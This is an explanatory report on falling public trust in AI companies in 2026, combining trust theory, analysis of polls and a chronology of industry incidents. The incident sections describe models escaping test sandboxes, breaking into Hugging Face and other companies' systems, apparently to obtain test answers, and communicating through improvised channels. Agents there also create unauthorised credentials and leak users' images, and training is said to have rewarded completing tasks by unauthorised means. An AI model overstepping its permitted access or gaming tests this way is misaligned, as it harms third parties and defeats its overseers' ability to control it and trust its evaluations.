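# Public Distrust of AI Companies After Repeated Failures, and What Would Rebuild Confidence

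## What does it mean to trust an AI company, and how is it measured?

Public trust in AI companies is people's willingness to depend on them without being able to check much of what they do. These companies, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), develop the large models behind chatbots and other products. A ChatGPT user cannot see how OpenAI tested the model, what happens to their conversations, or whether any staff objected to the release. People who never use a chatbot also depend on these companies, for instance when their hospital adopts an AI system.

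In 2026, a series of failures at leading AI companies came to light, some disclosed by the companies and others exposed by outsiders. Models acted outside the limits their developers had set, people misused the models, users disputed what companies did with their data, and employees clashed with managers over safety. Surveys from the same period show that trust was low and, in some places, falling, yet use of the products keeps rising. It is hard to say whether the failures caused the distrust, or what would reverse it, partly because pollsters, journalists and executives use "trust" to mean several different attitudes.

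### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In a widely used definition from management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Vulnerability is central to this definition because it means there is something to lose. Predictability is not enough for trust. Nobody brings bad news to a boss who always "shoots the messenger", because they can predict how the boss will react. An AI company that everyone expects to put its own interests first would similarly be predictable but not trusted.

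Earlier writers had proposed up to ten characteristics that make a party worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability means skill in a particular domain, and skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another. A company may be very good at training models but poor at securing them. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI) companies...* (2026), a question the polling firm put to Britons in September, is largely about ability, namely whether the companies can control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data.

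Benevolence is how much people believe the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described its absence when he said that Americans always suspect technology firms of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Common Dreams, 2026). Someone with this suspicion can still think very highly of Anthropic's engineers, but if anything, a company with bad intentions is more worrying when it is skilled.

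Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, and people judge it largely by whether actions match words. An AI company that promises to hold back any model that fails its safety tests, and then releases one that failed, damages its integrity even if the model harms nobody. Mayer and colleagues point out that a party that consistently pursues profit at all costs may still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that aim. The same would apply to a company that openly put winning the AI race above everything else.

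Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one of them can be enough to undermine trust. Their importance also changes over time. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, since people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through dealings with the other party. Most of the public knows AI companies through the news and has hardly any dealings with them beyond a chat window, so if the model holds, stories about broken promises should matter a good deal. The model also includes a general propensity to trust, which differs from person to person and exists before they know anything about the other party. Survey results therefore partly reflect the respondents' general willingness to trust, rather than their view of the company.

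Mayer and colleagues designed their model for one person trusting another inside an organisation, and warned that it might not generalise. Philosophers have also mostly focused on trust between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But there is some reason to think the model applies more widely. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reviewed research on public trust in those who manage hazards, such as regulators, scientists and businesses. Researchers had linked many qualities to trust, and statistical analyses repeatedly reduced them to two or three: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, openness and honesty. These closely match the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model.

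Distrust, in these terms, means expecting a company to be incompetent, dishonest or indifferent to the people it affects. This is different from having no view, and the difference matters a good deal when pollsters calculate their results.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A company can win trust that it does not deserve. In a short talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argued against the standard complaint that trust has declined and that someone ought to rebuild it. The people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. For O'Neill, the sensible aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", which means looking first at trustworthiness, a property of the party being judged, rather than at trust, which is other people's response to that party.

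Public trust in an AI company can change without a matching change in how trustworthy the company is. A good advertising campaign might raise trust while the company's safety practices stayed the same. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its own model and publishes the details may lose trust, even though publishing them is evidence of honesty. A fall in trust is also not always bad. If the public had wrongly assumed that developers could control their models, the fall corrects that mistake, and a campaign to reverse it without fixing the models would leave people worse off than before.

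O'Neill judges trustworthiness by whether a party is competent, honest and reliable. Her tests do not include benevolence, so a company with no particular concern for the public could pass if it consistently did what it said and did it well. This standard is less demanding than the one in Mayer and colleagues' model, which includes benevolence, and it is easier for outsiders to check because goodwill leaves few records compared with conduct. However, it does not cover cases where a company has made no promise and people have only its good intentions to rely on.

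O'Neill also argued that nobody can rebuild trust on another person's behalf, but a company can supply usable evidence that it is trustworthy. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions.

### Trust in whom, and to do what?

O'Neill thinks little of opinion polls about trust. If a pollster asks whether you trust greengrocers, the reasonable reply is "to do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Mayer and colleagues had also insisted, eighteen years earlier, that trust depends on the task.

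People's trust in AI depends on the task. In a YouGov (2026) survey of Americans, conducted from March 31 to April 2, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 23% of the same respondents trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

Surveys about "trust in AI" also commonly combine four different objects of trust. The first is the technology's output. In *How much, if at all, would you trust a specialised artificial intelligence...* (2026), YouGov asked Britons about trusting an AI tool to give them an accurate medical diagnosis. The second is the company, as in the September question about controlling models. The third is the leaders of AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) covers trustworthiness in general, whereas Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact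 the Midterms*, wrote that most American voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions "in society's best interests", which is a matter of benevolence. The fourth is the bodies that regulate the industry.

Survey results on trust can change depending on whom the question names. In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reproduces the results. On average, 48% agreed with the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data", while 54% said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that most people have trust or that most do not. But whom the question named may not explain the whole six-point difference, because one question was about protecting data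 and the other was about making rules. "Companies that use artificial intelligence" also includes banks and supermarkets, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The gap between trust in a chatbot's output and trust in the company behind it looks wider. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 67% trusted the accuracy of chatbots' health information at least somewhat. Yet most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* People can consistently believe a chatbot's advice about a rash and think badly of the company that made it. But part of the gap probably comes from the sample. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot,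 compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll for the BBC that they cite. Regular users had between three and five times the odds of trusting the output, so a sample with so many users will tend to overstate the public's trust.

Trust in a company can likewise differ from trust in its leader. Anthropic placed fifteenth among the hundred most visible brands in the reputation ranking that Axios (2026) published in May. In a later CNBC and Generation Lab poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, only 24% trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as TechSpot reported. Different people answered different questions in the two polls, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

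Some figures cited in this debate do not measure trust in AI companies. Euronews (2026) reported the same poll on AI leaders alongside a Pew Research Center finding that 52% of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But a person could feel that concern while trusting the companies completely, for example by expecting OpenAI to behave well and still fearing what its products will do to the job market.

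### Net trust

Pollsters often summarize the answers as net trust, the percentage of people who trust a company minus the percentage who distrust it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* states that net trust in Elon Musk's company xAI fell by 5.5 points in a year.

A net trust score, the share of people who trust a company minus the share who distrust it, hides how many people hold each view. A company that 10% trust and 10% distrust scores zero, and so does one that half the public trusts and half distrusts. Real cases are less extreme, but they can still hide differences. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans to rate government agencies in February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics scored plus 9 and the Drug Enforcement Administration plus 8. But 25% considered the drug agency untrustworthy and 10% said they did not know what to make of it, compared with 21% and 17% for the statistics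 bureau.

Changes in a net score are even harder to interpret. If 30% of people trust a company, 20% distrust it and 50% have no view, its net score is plus 10. If ten in every hundred people then move from no view to distrust, the score drops to zero, even though nobody has stopped trusting the company. This could plausibly happen to less famous developers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey*, 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Claude. As a company becomes better known, its net trust can move a long way in either direction because people are forming a first opinion. It is always worth asking for the trust and distrust percentages behind a net score.

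### Why use is weak evidence of trust

People say they distrust AI companies but keep using their products. One explanation is that the polls are wrong. Onora O'Neill has suggested something similar about experts in general, noting that people say they do not trust hospital consultants but are cross when their operations are delayed. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, she said the supposed crisis may be "more a matter of what we tell inquisitive pollsters".

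Mayer and colleagues give reasons to doubt this reading. They distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking one. People act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so a person with very little trust will still ask a chatbot for a recipe, because little is at stake. People may also go along with a party they distrust because a rule or a stronger authority protects them, or because they have no alternative. An employee whose firm has adopted an AI assistant has no alternative, and the same is largely true of anyone whose search engine now puts an AI summary above the results. The hospital patient has no alternative either, which weakens O'Neill's example, because wanting the operation shows need at least as clearly as it shows trust.

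In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all, so at least 21% must belong to both groups. Enock and Margetts' data show an association between use and trust, but the trust is in the output. The association could arise because use builds trust, because people who already trust the product are more likely to use it, or both. Better behavioural evidence would come from what people freely choose to share, such as medical records or access to a bank account, and from whether they check the results. Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk, so by their measure a user who verifies every answer has withheld trust.

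### What each kind of survey can establish

A single poll shows how many people in a population gave a particular answer at a particular time, and it can compare groups within the sample. It cannot show why people answered that way, and respondents do not always answer the question the pollster meant. Eiser and White asked people how far they trusted various sources on the risks of mobile phones. Friends and family scored well, even though respondents thought they knew more about the subject than their peers did. Eiser and White suspected that people had instead answered an easier question, whether they trusted their friends in general. People asked "Do you trust OpenAI?" may make a similar substitution, perhaps answering whether they like where AI is going.

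A repeated poll can show how attitudes change over time, but only if its wording, population and method stay the same, and often they do not. Ipsos has changed the list of countries in its yearly AI survey, so a shift in the global average may partly reflect which countries were included. Even when the comparison is sound, the timing of a change is only a clue to its cause. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years (Gallup, 2026). Much else happened that year besides the companies' failures, and a trend line cannot separate the effect of a security breach from that of a bad job market. Unless the pollster interviews the same people each time, the trend will also hide changes of opinion that cancel each other out.

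Only an experiment tests causes directly. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some respondents to read a report that a company lost control of a model and others to read something neutral, then ask both groups the same question about trust. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error is the effect of the report. Eiser and White call the change produced by new information marginal trust, as opposed to the baseline trust that ordinary polls record. In 2006 they found that researchers had studied marginal trust far less than baseline trust. An experiment can also show whether trust in a company differs from trust in its chief executive, if researchers ask half the sample about the company and the other half the same question about the executive.

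Survey experiments are artificial. Respondents are asked to read one story and answer minutes later, while in ordinary life they might have skipped it, heard the company's reply or forgotten it within days. Field studies are closer to real conditions but give up some control. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months while their firm introduced an appraisal system that they found more acceptable. The new system raised trust in top management by improving employees' views of management's ability, benevolence and integrity. This is decent support for the model, but these employees experienced the consequences of management's decisions every day, and most of the public has much less contact with an AI company.

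## Which failures became public in 2026?

AI developers themselves announced many of the failures that became public in 2026, and some of the people affected had never used the products. Before 2026, the best-known complaints concerned chatbot users who had come to harm, and their families made the harm public months later. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life that April. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over deaths and some over delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and introduced parental controls.

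### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI (2026), staff had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI had built an isolated environment for the test, but the models reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

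The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, the victim, the week before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. Hugging Face's security team had found an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) in its systems and was already containing it when the two companies made contact. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed the activity.

The email security firm Paubox reported that Hugging Face initially said the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it saw no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gave a fuller account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken complete control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.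 They had also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

The August report also showed that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In July the company had called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", which suggested that nobody could have prepared for it, although it conceded that its monitoring needed to improve. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating through an improvised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training may have made matters worse, because it had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unauthorised means.

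Losing control of a model is bad luck if the flaw was unforeseeable, but it shows poor judgement if the company's staff saw the signs and carried on. To its credit, OpenAI published this evidence against itself.

Some of OpenAI's statements were accurate but more reassuring than they should have been. On July 28, the company wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had created an administrator credential on OpenAI's own systems during a separate test on July 19. The statements are compatible because the first concerned only Hugging Face, but anyone it had reassured about OpenAI's next products had reason to reconsider after the second.

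OpenAI shut down the research prototype, accepted tighter controls that slowed its research, and delayed Astra. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he praised the company's cooperation and said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", a view that suits a business built on openly shared models. In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

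The day before OpenAI announced the breach, it said it had paused a different pre-release model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. About a week after the announcement, Anthropic said that its own models had got into real computer systems during testing, and Meta admitted something similar in the following weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

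### Warnings from inside Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. OpenAI's technical report probably had far fewer readers.

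Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, but he did not reveal an incident or show that anyone had come to harm. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

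Outsiders can rarely check claims about a company's priorities, so it matters whether colleagues support them. Two Anthropic employees supported this one, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. Neither company commented immediately, so the closest thing to a reply was Hubinger's post, which conceded the danger but not the charge of acting irresponsibly.

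Two days after the resignation, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how people had used its Claude models to do harm. The report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public learned of some up to nine months late. The people involved included suspected state hackers, criminals and sellers of spyware.

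Some of the harm was substantial. Suspected affiliates of a criminal group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. In Mali, a consultant who Anthropic believes worked with the country's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which ran without Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Other cases caused less harm. A group in Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket, but its test launch appears to have failed. Most of the influence operations reached few real people. In five cases of worrying biological research, Anthropic did not claim that the scientists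 meant harm.

Anthropic says that each time it stopped the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared what it knew with the authorities. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic selected the cases, withheld the names of the biological research institutions, and used the same publication to accuse several Chinese competitors of copying its models. At least one case has some outside support, since Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July. Most of the cases also reflect badly on Anthropic's own product, so the company is less likely to have invented them, unless sceptics are right that AI companies talk up dangers to make their products seem powerful. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and new, so they don't show how common misuse is.

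That same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, traces such calls by AI executives to the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that followed, and notes that the executives also wanted stronger federal and international regulation. Such a call is not itself a failure, but it raises the question of why the company making it does not slow down. The usual answer, as Stanciuc describes it, is that a company that stops gives the lead to its least cautious competitor. Anthropic did delay training its next model at the end of November. People who already suspected AI companies of recklessness could take Amodei's call as candour or as an admission of recklessness.

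### Google's silence and OpenAI's further disclosures

On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company. That company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left Gemini with internet access. Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real companies, and Sabin reports no damage beyond the unauthorised access.

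Irregular says it notified the AI companies involved in late July. Google then contacted the three victims but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. When the story came out, a Google security executive called safe development "critical" and said that Irregular had changed its testing.

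Google was probably no less competent than its competitors in this case. Irregular said that the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other developers' models, and an unnamed source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on what safeguards the tests should have. But Anthropic had announced break-ins by its own models around the end of July, when Google was first hearing about Gemini's. Nothing suggests that Google lied, but people learned of the hacks from a newspaper and might reasonably wonder what else the company has judged not worth disclosing.

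OpenAI disclosed more incidents the following week. Its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Mills based this account on information from the company, unnamed sources and other news outlets. The 53 images may have mattered more to ordinary users than any break-in at another company, because the agents had exposed material that people had given to ChatGPT. The leak came while scientists were disputing whether AI companies had used their unpublished work.

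OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". He called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. The company had said much the same in July, and the September disclosures don't contradict that assessment, but the list of lesser incidents had grown much longer by then.

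### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Unnamed sources supplied the figure and said it could grow.

The headline's term "security incidents" covers much more than break-ins in the article. The tens of thousands counted include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some come from tests in which staff deliberately provoked a model into misbehaving. The models' behaviour ranged from writing prompts for themselves to hijacking websites. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

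The total also depends on how much a company tests. In one set of experiments, Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model tasks that it could complete only by escaping the test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts, and Mills's sources say companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. A company that tests heavily can therefore find more incidents than one that hardly tests, even if its models are safer. Comparing raw counts encourages the public to trust the careless company more.

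Outside the laboratory, too, even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents if agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks. People in the industry disagreed about what to expect. Some at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face breach as a one-off caused by unusual tests on an unreleased model, and thought better controls would make future incidents less severe. Other executives and safety researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because developers would have to anticipate every possible way around a restriction.

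### The New York hearing and the OpenAI dismissals

On October 5, three former employees of AI companies testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Coxon appeared voluntarily. The council subpoenaed the other two, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Gioino (2026) describes their testimony in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

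Coxon's prediction that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI made headlines. He also called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). Nobody can check his forecast yet, but an auditor could check his claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". If he is right about that, there could be more lapses like the ones OpenAI described in August.

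Kokotajlo argued that developers may not know when their safety work has failed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, and it took OpenAI days to find out what they were doing. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI long before the breach and judged it from the outside. But his point matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a developer, because companies commonly cite evaluation results as evidence that a model is safe.

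Turner said he had opposed a deal between Google and the Pentagon that contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", and had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This is one man's account of a dispute he lost, but he was there, and the documents and dates could confirm or refute it. Gioino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk from AI is, which may have been honest but was hardly reassuring.

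Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

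The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. METR was one of two organisations OpenAI had asked in July to assess the Hugging Face breach. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

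Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies said. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten its staff into silence. The dispute damages OpenAI either way. Employees and independent evaluators are among the few people who can tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are accurate, and the case leaves some doubt about how freely they can talk to each other.

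### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a "trust collapse"

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Families had alleged much the same harms in 2025, and OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations remain unproven. If the states can show that OpenAI knew about the dangers while advertising the product as safe, the case will be about honesty as well as a defective product.

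The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It had begun its investigation that summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

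A subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish that anyone broke the law, but it could produce evidence that the companies did not choose to release. Most of what the public knows about the year's incidents comes from the developers' own reports, former employees or unnamed sources, so subpoenaed documents would be valuable even if they cleared the companies.

Pandey (2026), a journalist, wrote in November of "AI's trust collapse" in *AI's four colliding crises*. Pandey counted the Hugging Face breach as the first in a wave of safety revelations, which included reports that unvetted AI agents were accessing American bank accounts. Besides safety, the crises were political (voters had rejected data centres), financial (technology shares had fallen) and personal (Jensen Huang had resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia amid a scandal). All this came within weeks of a voluntary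 safety accord between AI companies and the White House. Nvidia's troubles reveal little about whether OpenAI or Google can control a model. The "collapse" was Pandey's interpretation of a bad autumn for the industry, and Pandey cited votes, share prices and even films about technology executives, but no survey of public trust.

### Failures of competence, integrity and control

A competence failure is a lack of skill or care, and an integrity failure is a lack of honesty or principle. A loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set. A single event can fit more than one category, and most losses of control also reveal some lack of competence. Companies have admitted most of the control failures and several of the competence failures, but the evidence for integrity failures consists largely of accusations that the companies dispute or have not answered.

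| Event and date it became public | Competence | Integrity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 21 | Staff saw warnings and let testing continue | None shown; OpenAI published the warnings itself | Models entered outside systems and OpenAI's own |
| Test break-ins at Anthropic and Meta, July and August | Inadequate safeguards during tests | None shown | Models entered real systems |
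| Coxon's resignation, September 8, and testimony, October 5 | Alleged: too little checking of AI-written code | Alleged: competition placed above safety | A forecast of future loss |
| Anthropic's misuse report, September 10 | Safeguards did not stop some users before they did harm | None shown | None; people directed the models |
| Google's break-ins, September 18 | Faulty test run by Irregular | About seven weeks of public silence | Gemini entered three companies' systems |
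| OpenAI's further disclosures, late September | Slow review, as Altman admitted | None shown | Agents posted users' images and breached a government site |
| Tens of thousands of incidents, September 26 | Unclear; the count depends on the amount of testing | None shown | Many attempts, mostly without known harm |
| Turner's account of the Pentagon deal, October 5 | None alleged | Alleged: Google signed before finishing its review of his proposals | None alleged |
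| OpenAI's dismissals, October 9 | None alleged | Disputed: a breach of policy, or a company putting its interests before safety | None alleged |
| State attorneys general suits, June and October | Alleged: an unsafe product | Alleged: false assurances of safety | Not the main complaint |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, October | No finding yet | No finding yet | No finding yet |

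## How far has trust fallen, and did the failures cause it?

In a May 2026 Gallup survey, slightly fewer Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly than a year earlier, and far fewer young adults did. Gallup finished the interviews ten weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain the decline. Most surveys that have tracked these attitudes for several years also stop before the breach. Pollsters who surveyed people after the breach mostly asked about AI in general rather than the companies. Where they repeated an earlier question, opinion had barely changed or had improved.

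### How large is the decline?

In their yearly survey, Bentley University and Gallup asked Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (*Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

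A four-point fall is only just large enough to be more than chance. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults on May 4–11, and the previous year's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Report* (2025) had 3,007 respondents. The 2024 survey had 5,835 respondents and a margin of error of 2.1 points (Bentley University and Gallup, 2024). If the later surveys had a similar design, the 2025 and 2026 figures would need to differ by about 3.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The much bigger fall among young adults rests on fewer interviews, but it is probably real because young adults also gave more negative answers to Gallup's other questions about AI.

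Gallup points out that trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, so it had not reached a new low. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level (40%). Only young people have clearly become more negative than before. The share of them who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

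Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, not only the developers. The polling firm Morning Consult asks whether people trust specific AI brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages the net trust of ten brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. As in Gallup's series, the fall reversed only part of an earlier rise. The exact level is uncertain because the report's breakdown by type of respondent puts the average for all adults at 11.7 in March and April.

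Most people had no opinion of these brands. On average, 25% trusted a brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% did not know. For Anthropic, 73% did not know. OpenAI was better known, with 32% trusting it, 23% distrusting it and 44% unsure. So more Americans trusted OpenAI than distrusted it a few months before the breach.

Morning Consult got a much worse result for the industry as a whole. It asked 1,048 adults on May 6 which groups could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and AI companies had a net score of minus 14. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, since "Gemini" suggests a product and "AI companies" an industry. In that survey, 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports an even worse score in closely contested congressional districts, where 23% had a favourable view of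 AI companies and 65% an unfavourable one. Navigator, a progressive polling project, dated those results July 1, so they too came before the breach.

The longest series, from the Pew Research Center, measures worry rather than trust. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Almost all of the large increase between 2021 and 2026 therefore took place in a single year, well before the failures of 2026.

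Quinnipiac University found a later rise in pessimism than Pew and Gallup did. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 55% in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Question wording may explain some of the difference in timing. Pew and Gallup both offer a middle answer, and 52% of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac's published results show no such option, so people with mixed feelings who lean slightly pessimistic would count as pessimists.

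### Differences by age, party and country

Younger Americans have the worst opinion of AI on most of these questions. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to be negative for them personally. In Laughlin's data, net trust in AI brands averaged 4.1 among Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 17.7 among millennials, the next generation up.

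But older people were the most distrustful when Morning Consult asked about AI itself rather than the brands. Among those aged 65 and over, 48% did not trust it at all, about twice the share of millennials. The young may object more to the companies and the old more to the technology, although two questions are weak evidence for that. Laughlin also notes that Generation Z gives lower scores to consumer brands of all kinds. This could explain young people's low trust, but not a ten-point fall in one year.

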